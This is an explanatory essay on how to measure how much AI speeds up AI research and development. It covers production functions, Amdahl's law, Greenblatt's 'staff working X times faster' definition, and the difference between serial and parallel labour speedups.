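# Measuring how much AI speeds up research by comparing it with faster human staff

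## The inputs to AI research and why people want a speedup number

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. The most advanced of it happens at a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, known as frontier AI companies or laboratories. Their staff now hand parts of this work to the AI systems they build. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this change within the company. Until 2023, staff there wrote code and documents much as they would at any other technology firm. Then they began copying snippets of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used coding agents, AI systems that write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files at a time.

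If AI helps to build better AI, each improvement could speed up the next, so companies, forecasters and outside evaluators want to know how much AI helps. They usually express this as a speedup, meaning how many times faster the work goes than it would without AI. What "the work" covers is less clear than it sounds, because research needs a great deal of computing hardware as well as people, and an assistant that writes code quickly does not add hardware.

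### What the staff do and what they work with

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research work between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs, and build datasets and the simulated environments where models train. The jobs overlap in practice, and both involve reading other people's work and talking to colleagues, including in meetings.

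When the workshop behind that report took place in July 2025, AI helped most with the engineering. One machine learning researcher there said that a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours, though he was describing well-chosen tasks. There is much less evidence about other parts of the job. For example, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that people supervise large training runs with rules of thumb and improvised interventions, and that data on how well AI can help with this remain limited.

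The inputs to AI research include the staff's work, which economists call labour, computing power, or compute, and data. Laboratories use compute in three ways. Experiment compute goes into trying out ideas, mostly in training runs whose results never reach the public. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model for release. Inference compute goes into running models, and here it means the compute that AI research assistants use. Outsiders know very little about what laboratories spend on data.

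Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected what outsiders know about these quantities. They cite one estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 R&D compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. Staff numbers at frontier laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Because laboratories are used to staff and hardware growing together, past experience is a poor guide to what would happen if AI assistance multiplied labour without adding hardware.

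Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their research spending goes to inference, but it is rising fast. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from near zero in February to roughly $600 by late August. Inference could still be a small share if it started from almost nothing, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that it remains a small part of the research budget compared with staff and experiments.

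### Production functions

A production function is a rule that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) applies the idea to AI research by treating computers as capital, researchers as the labour that employs it, and new knowledge as the output. The most popular rule is the Cobb-Douglas form:

Y = L^a C^(1−a)

Here Y is research output, L is labour, C is compute for experiments, and a is a number between 0 and 1. If labour grows by 1% and compute is fixed, output grows by about a%. Under standard assumptions, a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's exponent, so labour's share of the budget is an estimate of a. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite put researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of training models. Doubling labour multiplies output by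 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, if a is one third, and by about 1.41 if a is one half.

Cobb-Douglas builds in one particular answer to the question of how well labour can stand in for compute. The CES form (for constant elasticity of substitution) leaves the answer open:

Y = (a L^r + (1−a) C^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ−1)/σ

The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and researchers who are short of chips can make up much of the loss by thinking harder. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

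Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of labour and one of compute, and a is one half. Compute stays fixed while labour grows. Output, which starts at 1, becomes:

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour doubles | Labour grows tenfold | Labour grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 | 3.16 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | no ceiling |

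The three lower rows are hard to tell apart after a doubling, but they differ by more than a factor of two after a tenfold increase. A company that has seen only modest gains from AI may therefore have learned very little about which row it is in, and people worry about the large gains.

There are reasonable arguments for both high and low values. Researchers with more time to think can design experiments carefully and test ideas at small scale first, which saves compute. But they eventually have to test whether an idea works in a large model, and more thinking can't replace that test. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought take the hardware limit seriously because a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once and training a new generation of models may take months. They also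 think there are plausible ways around it, because better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the more easily a company can replace people with compute, the more its mix of the two should have shifted. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. The paper then measures compute as the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, which cost more as those models grow. This gave a σ of −0.10. Theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value in the top row of the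 table.

So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, and the observations themselves are unreliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. According to the estimate quoted above, OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The two sources may define research and training differently, but research compute is still too uncertain to determine σ, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate of σ could be badly wrong for this reason.

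### Amdahl's law

Bottlenecks also arise inside labour, because AI speeds up some of what staff do and leaves the rest alone. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science, covers this case. If a share p of the work goes s times faster, the whole goes

1 / ((1−p) + p/s)

times faster. Take an engineer who spends half her time writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, her work as a whole goes 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.82 times faster. If the coding takes no time at all, it goes twice as fast, and there the gains end. For the whole to go ten times faster, AI has to speed up more than nine tenths of the work, however quick it is at its own part.

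The 1.82 and the 2 also appear in the table, in the row for an elasticity of 0.5, because the CES formula with σ at 0.5 takes the same average as Amdahl's law. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, observes that Amdahl's law combines the parts of a system as a weighted harmonic mean, an average that the slowest parts dominate.

Jones considers an extreme case in which a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines of all kinds and two thirds on people, and the machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. Progress is then 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law alone accounts for a factor of 1.5. The other factor of 1.5 arises because the laboratory no longer has to pay for the machine tasks and can spend that money on people. If AI performs only half of the machine tasks, and equipment such as microscopes does the rest, the speedup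 falls to a factor of 1.44.

Progress speeds up much more when AI takes on a wider range of tasks. In the same model, an infinitely productive AI that also takes over a quarter of the human tasks makes progress 4 times faster, while one that takes over 90% of them makes it 225 times faster. These figures depend on how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones takes his value for that strength from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which looked at variation among people rather than machines, so it bears only indirectly on AI. He also expects the effect to vary by field. Extreme intelligence might help pure mathematics or software design a great deal, but drug development much less, because experiments make up more of the work there. AI research involves both software design and experiments.

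### How far experts think automation will go

Amdahl's law takes the list of tasks as given. Participants at a closed, day-and-a-half workshop run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, disagreed about, among other things, whether that fairly describes AI research. They came from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Toner and colleagues report that those with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. The two groups often talked past each other because they pictured automation unfolding differently.

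In the most dramatic scenario, AI first raises productivity by perhaps 20%, then takes over more and more of the work until it multiplies productivity by 10, then 100, then 1,000. In a second scenario, automation grows in the same way, but each round of research yields too little to sustain the next, and capabilities level off. Other participants thought in terms of Amdahl's law, with AI automating code and experiments but not whole new research programmes, so that people still limit the pace. In the last scenario, the list of tasks keeps growing as researchers find that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Progress might then be very fast even though humans remain central to it.

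Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence can settle the disagreement between sceptics and optimists about AI progress in advance, because the two groups interpret the same results differently. When a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics see a limit on its general intelligence, while optimists see clumsy software that will soon be fixed. When AI takes over another set of tasks, optimists expect the trend to continue, while sceptics reply that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check. Participants in the discussion still broadly agreed that an explosive scenario is possible and warrants preparation now. The discussion took place before the 2026 surge in agent use at OpenAI, but heavier use would not by itself show which group is right.

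### Three claims, and who wants the number

Someone who quotes a speedup may mean that tasks take less time, that staff produce more of value, or that AI progress goes faster. These are different claims. Suppose an engineer used to take eight hours to make a set of charts, and an agent now makes them in one. The task takes an eighth of the time, but if nobody much needed the charts, her output is worth hardly more than before unless she uses the seven free hours well. Even if she does, her team's experiments may still be waiting for chips, in which case the next model arrives no sooner.

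The published figures mix these things. Cunningham and colleagues list self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times from technical workers surveyed by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, and of roughly 4 times from Anthropic staff. They also cite an eightfold rise between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 in the lines of code each Anthropic engineer merges per day. None of these figures measures AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and that research output should rise by less than the uplift on human tasks because labour is only one input. In the Cobb-Douglas example with a = 1/3, four times the labour yields 1.59 times the output.

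Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, limits his definition of acceleration to labour. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, he calls AI assistance a tenfold acceleration if it is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work ten times faster. He warns that a fivefold acceleration of labour would not necessarily make research five times faster.

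Several AI companies name automated AI R&D in their safety frameworks as a trigger for stronger safeguards, and a speedup number would help them tell when that trigger has been reached. Forecasters need the number for their models. Cunningham and colleagues have usable estimates for most links in the feedback loop between better AI and faster research, but almost no evidence on how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, so they rely on staff surveys. Outside evaluators also want the number. In a note on that paper, METR (2026) explains that it assesses risks from frontier AI and therefore wants to know how capable future systems will be and whether to expect an acceleration. The two METR researchers who wrote the note cannot rule out a substantial one.

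Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, and they propose a set of metrics that includes headcount, researchers' use of time, and the share of R&D spending that goes to capital. The set is meant for policymakers deciding what companies should report, and for companies judging whether human review is keeping up with what AI produces. Companies hold most of this information, and outsiders see only a patchy share of it, almost all disclosed voluntarily. Toner and colleagues note that companies may have reason to release the parts that help them attract investment.

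## What "as useful as staff working ten times faster" means

Greenblatt wrote *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* by the end of 2024 to give people a common way to name levels of AI capability when discussing misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. His definition compares two versions of the same AI company. In one, staff work at ordinary speed with current AI. In the other, staff work Y times faster but have only old AI systems to help them. If the two versions are equally useful for making more powerful AIs, current AI accelerates the company's labour by a factor of Y.

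Y is a serial labour speedup, because each employee finishes a sequence of steps sooner. A parallel labour speedup instead compares AI with a larger staff.

### The conditions

"Useful" here refers only to helping make more powerful AIs. An assistant that greatly helped the sales team would add little to Y.

The fast staff may use only AI systems that were publicly available in January 2023. Greenblatt gives the staff with current AI an inference budget equal to total salaries, so the speedup doesn't depend on unlimited spending.

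He also assumes that staff use the AI widely and that the company has had a reasonable time to learn to use it, for example six months. During that time the company is not allowed to improve the AI through fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) or better elicitation (the prompts, tools and other software that draw out a model's abilities). Y therefore describes what a system can do for a company that has adapted to it. A company that surveys its staff a week after a release is not measuring Y, and it may never be able to. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, thinks that Anthropic staff probably had Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in the last quarter of 2025 and used Mythos Preview, a stronger model, in the next quarter. At that pace, a new model arrives before anyone has used the old one for six months.

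Finally, Greenblatt leaves out the help AI gives to hardware research. He calls this a pragmatic simplification and notes that hardware research has longer lead times. An AI that designed much better chips could speed up AI progress a great deal without raising Y. He does expect similar speedups in other research done entirely in software, if results are as easy to measure as in AI research and developers have optimised the AIs for it as much.

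### Why he measures labour

Greenblatt chose not to measure the speedup of AI progress as a whole because, he argues, it depends on facts that have little to do with how capable the AI is. These include how much a shortage of compute holds research back and how much progress comes from more hardware rather than better algorithms. Two people could agree about everything a model can do but disagree about its effect on progress because only one of them thinks chips are the bottleneck.

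He considers measuring only the speedup of algorithmic progress, which would leave out hardware growth. But algorithms improve through experiments, so the disagreement about compute would come back, and he sees little benefit in the narrower measure.

The distinction also helps reconcile some claims that seem to conflict. In April 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was well short of doubling the pace of its progress. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers a serial labour speedup above 2. Both can be right because Kwa's estimate covers only labour.

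Greenblatt admits that a labour measure still depends on some outside factors, since a laboratory's habits, the price of inference and the kind of research it does all affect how useful an AI is there. He also rejects some other ways of naming capability levels. One is the length of task an AI can do, measured in the time a human expert would need. He was not confident that task length would be the key variable, and did not know how to measure it even in principle. He thinks descriptions of how intelligent a system seems are worth having, but that people disagree about them radically.

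### The threefold and tenfold levels

He nevertheless used both task length and impressions of intelligence to describe what he thought particular speedups would look like. These descriptions are rough guesses from late 2024, and the definition doesn't depend on them.

A "3x AI" would seem about as smart as an engineer in the bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires. It would know far more than such a person, work faster and more persistently, and be better at resolving software problems on its own, but it would sometimes do very stupid things. Some of the speedup would come from close collaboration with people and some from longer tasks the AI did alone. Greenblatt matched this level to tasks of about four hours, and put three question marks after the figure.

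A "10x AI" would seem as smart as a median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic and keep its advantages in knowledge and speed, but it would still be somewhat less robust than a human. He matched it to tasks that take about two days, again adding three question marks to the estimate.

By 2026, the length of the tasks AIs could complete seemed to be a poor guide to speedup. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimated how long software engineering tasks could be before AIs failed half of them, for tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. For publicly available models with good supporting software, his answer was somewhere between a month and several years of human work. Yet he guessed that the serial labour speedup at Anthropic that spring, with a model better than the public ones, was only about 1.55. Someone who applied the 2024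 scale to "months of work" would have expected a speedup far above ten. This mismatch doesn't refute the four-hour guess, which concerned tasks in general, and Greenblatt thinks that AIs manage much shorter tasks when the tasks are picked at random from an AI company's internal work.

### The 2026 version of the test

Greenblatt restated the definition in April 2026, after Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain among its staff from Mythos Preview. It was unclear what fourfold meant. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he offered a straightforward reading, that Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical employees had no AI assistance but did four hours of work in every hour without burning out.

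The speedup is the X at which the company would be equally happy to have the AI or staff who work X times faster, judging only by productivity and ignoring safety. Kwa uses the same test and calls it "serial researcher uplift".

Both versions speed up every activity, and Greenblatt lists meetings, coding, thinking and writing. Including meetings makes the test demanding. Suppose staff spend a fifth of their time in meetings, which AI does nothing to shorten. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to make everything else 16 times faster to make their work four times faster overall, and it could never make their work more than five times faster. Staff could exceed this limit only by changing how they work, for instance by dropping meetings that AI had made unnecessary.

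The two companies would also do different work. A reader commenting on the Redwood Research blog pointed out that fast staff without AI would still write less code than ordinary staff with it. Writing code by hand would still take more staff time than having an AI write it, so the fast staff would spend more of their time on other things. The reader thought this difference was a flaw in the test, but still preferred the test to counting the share of work that AI does, because that share doesn't account for how AI changes what a company works on.

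The objection is correct about what would happen, but the company only has to value the two situations equally, even if they produce different amounts of each kind of output. The difficulty is that someone has to judge that value. An employee who answers "1.5" must weigh a large amount of code against a smaller amount and more careful thought, and the definition of X doesn't specify how to do that.

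### Staff who wait for experiments

An employee who works ten times faster still has to wait for training runs. In an online discussion of signs that artificial general intelligence was near, a commenter pointed out to Greenblatt that if employees spend half their time writing code and half waiting for runs because the whole company is short of compute, writing code ten times faster would raise their output by only about 80%. Greenblatt agreed, but added that such employees would change their workflows to spend less time waiting, and that he counts this adaptation as part of the speedup.

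Both versions of the company in the comparison have the same chips and the same queues. If staff working ten times faster would raise output by 82%, then AI that raises output by 82% is as useful as they are. The definition gives this AI a speedup of ten rather than 1.8, because X is the speed of the staff in the comparison.

The following figures come from Amdahl's law, for a company where half of staff time goes on waiting and nobody changes their workflow:

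| Staff speed | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| 20 | 1.90 |
| No limit | 2.00 |

Staff at twenty times normal speed produce only 14% more than staff at five times normal speed. An evaluator would therefore need to measure the company's output extremely accurately to infer X from it. If AI more than doubled output, perhaps by finding ways to run the same experiments on less compute, staff at any speed in the table would not produce as much.

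In reality, fast staff could look for those savings too. Greenblatt argued in the same discussion that engineers, besides launching experiments, find ways to run them on less compute and make them easier to set up. He was answering a critic who had argued that results from small experiments often fail to carry over to large models, which would limit how much compute good engineering can save. The commenter with the 80% example expected companies to adapt in another way, by giving more of their compute to their best people.

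Greenblatt's original post offers a shortcut for excluding waiting time by estimating how much AI speeds people up, on average, at only the tasks that aren't held up by delays or costs in the environment. In the commenter's example, only the coding is left, so the speedup is again tenfold.

The shortcut can go wrong when AI helps very unevenly. Greenblatt gave the example of staff who divide their time equally between two interchangeable lines of research. AI makes the first 30 times faster and is useless for the second. If staff keep to the old division, the work as a whole goes 1.94 times faster. If everyone moves to the first line, the gain could exceed tenfold, depending on how quickly returns to that line diminish. He thought such specialisation would probably make a twofold difference in practice.

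*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* reverses the comparison by describing a company with fewer researchers and less time than today's laboratories, but the same total compute. Anyone who expects that company to make much less algorithmic progress should also expect much more from a laboratory with many fast automated researchers. Expecting it to do nearly as well implies that staff speed matters little. The slow company is easier to judge because most researchers have been short of time, but none have worked at ten times normal speed.

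Greenblatt has largely settled the rules by stipulating that the chips stay the same and the staff may reorganise. But how well they would reorganise is an empirical question, and no company has ever had staff who work ten times faster.

### Training methods that need AI

Removing AI from the comparison company might take away the AIs used to train new models, as well as the assistants its staff use. A commenter on Greenblatt's original post raised the case of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them partly using other AIs, which generate data and grade answers. It is unclear whether a company whose staff thought twice as fast, but who had no earlier AIs for these jobs, could build an equally good reasoning model on the same budget.

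The commenter was unsure. The training method might not work at all, and the company would have to find a much less effective one. In that case, under the definition, whichever model helped train the first reasoning models had already more than doubled AI research labour. Nobody would describe it that way, because that model did not do the work of a second staff.

Greenblatt replied that he meant AI's acceleration of work that employees might do or would typically do. That includes some use of AI to generate data and grade answers, because employees would otherwise do it themselves. It doesn't include uses such as reinforcement learning, which improves a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding its successes. The model generates its own training data this way, so a literal ban on AI-generated data would ban reinforcement learning. Greenblatt acknowledged that his clarification made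 the definition less precise.

The commenter then pointed out that the narrower definition could fail in the opposite direction. Reinforcement learning trains models in simulated environments that score their attempts. An AI might be mediocre at the work people typically do but able to mass-produce new environments. If these were so useful that AI progress became explosive, the AI would transform the field even though its labour speedup could be below 2. The commenter thought this unlikely in the short term and accepted the imprecise definition for now.

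It is hard to say how likely such an AI is. In 2026 Greenblatt was still unsure whether environment building was the kind of task AIs excel at. People cannot easily check whether an environment is reasonable, and it is unclear how much harm is done if many are flawed.

The case also shows that "work employees would typically do" is hard to define. Research engineers already build environments as part of their jobs. A company with AI might build thousands for every one it would have built by hand, and the definition doesn't specify at what number this stops being typical work. Counting all of this work can also overstate AI's benefit. METR (2026) calls something a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it easy, and it is worth much less than the time it would once have taken. A mass-produced environment could be a Cadillac task or the most valuable thing the company makes,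 and we can't tell which from its novelty.

Another reply in the thread suggested that AI would reach the "2x" level if it doubled the speed of work that people would otherwise or typically do, or if AI progress as a whole went more than 1.5 times faster. The second condition would cover the mass producer of environments, but it would also bring back the factors that Greenblatt had wanted to exclude, such as the supply of chips. The reply didn't specify whether the faster progress had to come from AI use. If any cause counts, a company could cross the threshold by buying a lot of hardware, with no change in its AI.

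The either-or rule works as an alarm, which only has to go off at the right time, but it does not give a value for X. A better-worded restriction cannot fully solve the problem either, because AI changes what employees typically do. A task list based on today's jobs will miss new methods, while one that is updated as jobs change will eventually include work that no staff could do without AI, however fast they were.

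### Which AI the comparison staff may use

Greenblatt's two versions have different baselines. In the 2024 version, the fast staff have the AI that was public in January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT launched. In the 2026 version, they have no AI, or only AIs from 2020.

The choice between these dates probably makes little difference, because Anthropic's staff only started coding with chatbots in 2023. For example, if the AI of January 2023 made staff 5% faster, a speedup of 1.55 over no AI would be a speedup of about 1.48 over the January 2023 baseline.

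Using a more recent baseline changes the number much more. Greenblatt told a reader that he put the serial labour speedup from Claude Opus 4.5 at around 1.3, against 1.55 for Mythos. Measured from Opus 4.5, Mythos gave a speedup of only about 1.19. Someone who asks what Mythos added for staff could reasonably mean either figure, so neither is very informative without its baseline.

When Greenblatt compares AI with top human experts, he keeps the baseline old by giving the experts only the AI of January 2023. He does this because experts with current AI might hand over most or all of the work to it, and he would then be comparing the AI with itself.

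The baseline often depends on which records exist. Kwa uses Anthropic's figures for code output, which compare the second quarter of 2026 with the average for 2021 to 2024. Staff already had chatbots for the last two of those years, so a speedup calculated from these figures is not quite the speedup compared with having no AI.

A second ambiguity is whether the staff have never used coding agents or have just lost them. In an update on its developer research, METR (2026) quotes a developer who compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If AI vanished tomorrow, people like him might work more slowly than they did in 2022, at least until they got back into practice, and this would inflate the measured speedup.

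An evaluator can remove both ambiguities by stating the date of the AI that the comparison staff may use and assuming that they are well practised at working with nothing better. That assumption will become harder to picture as fewer employees remember working that way.

### Engineering alone or everything staff do

During the exchange about reasoning models, Greenblatt suggested a narrower measure, which is how much more productive research engineers would have to be to match AI's contribution to research engineering. Research engineering has a clearer scope than AI research as a whole, and trials comparing work done with and without AI could in principle measure the effect. He considered this measure more straightforward in the short term but less meaningful in the longer term.

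The two measures already give different results. In April 2026 Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the figure was about 1.75 for research engineering and 1.55 for all activities. If engineering took half of staff time, Amdahl's law would imply a speedup of about 1.4 for everything else. If AI helped only with engineering, engineering would have to take 83% of staff time for the two guesses to be consistent. Neither calculation allows for staff changing what they work on, but together they show that the implied speedup for other work depends heavily on how much of research one counts as engineering.

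People disagree about that share, and about how much the rest matters. In the discussion of AGI indicators, one critic divided research labour into routine programming, harder design work, new ideas, and high-level decisions about which approaches to pursue. The critic argued that AI short of AGI might speed up routine programming a great deal, but senior researchers would still have to think and talk to one another at human speed. On this view, such AI might double the staff's overall productivity but could not multiply it by ten.

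The critic was answering Greenblatt, who had said that engineering was most of the labour. Greenblatt had spoken to people with relevant experience, who mostly thought that research taste (the ability to choose good ideas and experiments) mattered somewhat, but that many people had it and that fast execution was at least as important. To him, AI companies' eagerness to hire fast, capable engineers seemed to support this view.

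In an AI research task Greenblatt tried in early 2026, the system made as much progress as a strong human professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. He found that it was poor at finding ideas and deciding which ones to pursue, and that it spent much of its effort on small adjustments. He still thinks that a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, and that very fast engineers with unremarkable taste would speed up that progress considerably.

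Another participant in the AGI discussion, a software engineer with 35 years' experience but none in AI research, suggested that experts who no longer do routine work might lose the information that guides their best decisions. An employee who ran ten times faster would still do that work and learn from it. So handing over the engineering could bring a gain there but a loss elsewhere, which would show up only in a measure of all staff work.

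The choice between the two measures is a matter of definition, so anyone publishing a figure need only state which one they used. Converting one into the other is harder because it requires knowing how much good judgement is worth compared with fast execution, which Greenblatt and his critics disagree about.

### When people contribute little

Greenblatt limits how far up the scale the definition should go. Above the tenfold level he places "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which beats the best human experts at virtually every task that can be done remotely, works at least twice as fast, and costs no more than five times as much. He thought such systems might accelerate labour more than thirtyfold, but called the figure very unclear. In a later comment, he wished he had included another level, probably somewhat below this one, at which AI could fully automate AI research.

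X may still have a value at that point, namely how fast an all-human company would have to work to match one where AIs did all the research. But that value would depend heavily on what the AIs cost, how fast they ran and how well research divides among many copies of them. Greenblatt chose to measure labour so that people could discuss capability without first agreeing on these things.

If AIs outperformed experts at nearly everything, Greenblatt expects that wages would fall and compute prices would rise. An inference budget equal to staff salaries would then buy less and less AI. He noticed this problem when setting the cost condition for expert-dominating AI, and suggested using the wages and compute prices that earlier trends would have produced. The same fix could work for the inference budget.

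An employee can form some view of what her team would do with twice the time, because she has had slow weeks and busy ones. She has no experience of a company running fifty times faster, whose staff would live through almost a year of work each week, so that comparison is hard to imagine. If the AIs also had ideas that no one on the staff would ever have had, the staff might not match them at any speed. Greenblatt stops using the measure once human labour is obsolete, partly because people understand even less about what AI systems will be like by then.

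For that period, forecasters have another milestone, called parity. AI research reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow it down more than removing all the people would. Greenblatt uses parity alongside the labour speedup in his 2026 forecasts. Unlike X, parity does not require imagining people working faster than anyone ever has.

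## Faster staff, more staff and better staff

A company could increase its research labour with faster staff, more staff or better staff. Speed helps more than extra people when researchers have to understand one result before designing the next experiment, because extra people can't start that experiment early. A team with forty unrelated bugs to fix could benefit just as much from extra people. A better researcher might recognise that neither the experiment nor the bug fixes are worth doing.

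AI assistance has some of the effects of faster staff, more staff and better staff. It writes code quickly, a company can run many copies of it, and it has knowledge the staff lack. A tenfold gain could therefore refer to speed, headcount or quality, and a claim of one means little unless it is clear which is meant.

### What a larger staff adds

In the Redwood Research post on Mythos, Greenblatt defines a parallel labour speedup using the same indifference test he uses for speed. The company would give up its AI and have X times as many staff. The new staff would have the same spread of skills and knowledge as the current staff, including knowledge of the company, so they would need no training. The speedup is the value of X at which the company would be equally happy with the larger staff or with its AI.

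Greenblatt considers a parallel speedup much less useful than a serial speedup of the same size. Someone who works ten times faster can do ten people's separate tasks one after another in the time the ten would take. But ten people usually can't complete a chain of dependent steps in a tenth of the time one person would take.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. In AI research, faster staff can at least shorten the work between training runs.

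Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, also points to duplicated work. A second factory doubles the supply of goods, but a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds almost nothing. One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* worried that 1,000 research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times.

People can avoid some duplication by telling one another what they are doing, but that takes time too. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950. Managers reduce this burden by dividing the work into teams, but then somebody has to fit the teams' results together.

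### Converting headcount into speed

Forecasters usually describe these losses with a power law:

Effective labour = s × N^λ

Here s is the speed at which people work and N is the number of people, both relative to the present company. If the parallelisation exponent λ is 1, ten times the staff is as good as ten times the speed, and if λ is 0, extra staff add nothing. Extra staff match a tenfold serial speedup when N^λ = 10, so the company needs 10^(1/λ) times its present staff. If λ is 0.5, it needs 100 times the staff.

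| λ | Staff that match double speed | Staff that match tenfold speed | Speed that matches tenfold staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 27 times | 5.0 times |
| 0.6 | 3.2 times | 46 times | 4.0 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 316 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | about 2,150 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 100,000 times | 1.6 times |

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider a company that replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable but think 30 times faster. They set λ at 0.6 and use a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour has an exponent of 0.5 and compute stays fixed. The extra speed alone makes software progress 30^0.5, or about 5.5, times faster. The extra copies alone make it 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or about 2.8, times faster. Together they make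 it about 15 times faster.

Parallel and serial speedups are easy to confuse. In an online exchange about the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will automate AI research, a participant started from the model's estimate of current coding uplift, which was 1.8 for the start of 2026. One of the model's developers replied that this was a parallel speedup. The model sets λ at 0.5, so the serial speedup was the square root of 1.8, or about 1.34.

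The same confusion could affect the fourfold gain that Anthropic reported from Mythos Preview. If employees were picturing four times as many colleagues, their answer would imply a serial speedup of 1.5 at a λ of 0.3, 2 at a λ of 0.5 and 2.6 at a λ of 0.7. The lowest of these is close to Greenblatt's own guess of 1.55.

### How well anyone knows the exponent

Economists call the losses from parallel research the "stepping on toes" effect. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined published estimates and found an average exponent of around 0.2. It also found some evidence of publication bias, and higher exponents in studies that measured research resources by labour.

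The 0.2 figure does not apply directly to an AI company. These studies concern research resources in general, which can include money and equipment. Rival organisations may also duplicate one another's work in a way that colleagues would not. And when a field grows quickly, its new recruits may be less able than its existing researchers, whereas the parallel speedup assumes they are equally good.

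If a country employs many more researchers but its technology improves only slightly faster, the researchers may be duplicating work, or new ideas may have become harder to find. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) fits a model with both effects to US productivity data and concludes that the data cannot separate them. Refitting the model to 100 resampled versions of the data gave a negative λ in six cases, which would mean that extra researchers slow progress down. The estimate of the combined returns to research was much more precise. A forecast of long-run growth may need only those combined returns, but converting staff into speed requires λ itself.

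AI forecasters have mostly chosen values that seem reasonable to them. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 but say they know of no good evidence for it. Davidson's 2023 forecasting model used 0.7. According to *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, lowering that value to 0.1 delayed full automation by five years under the model's best-guess settings and by two years under its aggressive ones.

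Davidson has also suggested 0.4, in an online exchange with Greenblatt. That value implies that 1,000 average researchers are only as good as one average researcher working 16 times faster, which Greenblatt found implausible. But he thought it fairly reasonable that 1,000 researchers might equal 100 working 2.5 times faster, which also follows from 0.4. His own median was about 0.55 for changes of the size a company is likely to see.

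His objection suggests that λ falls as the staff grows, because the first few colleagues can take on clearly separate jobs but the thousandth may struggle to find useful work. If so, a value that fits a doubling of staff could be badly wrong for a hundredfold increase, and so could the larger numbers in the table.

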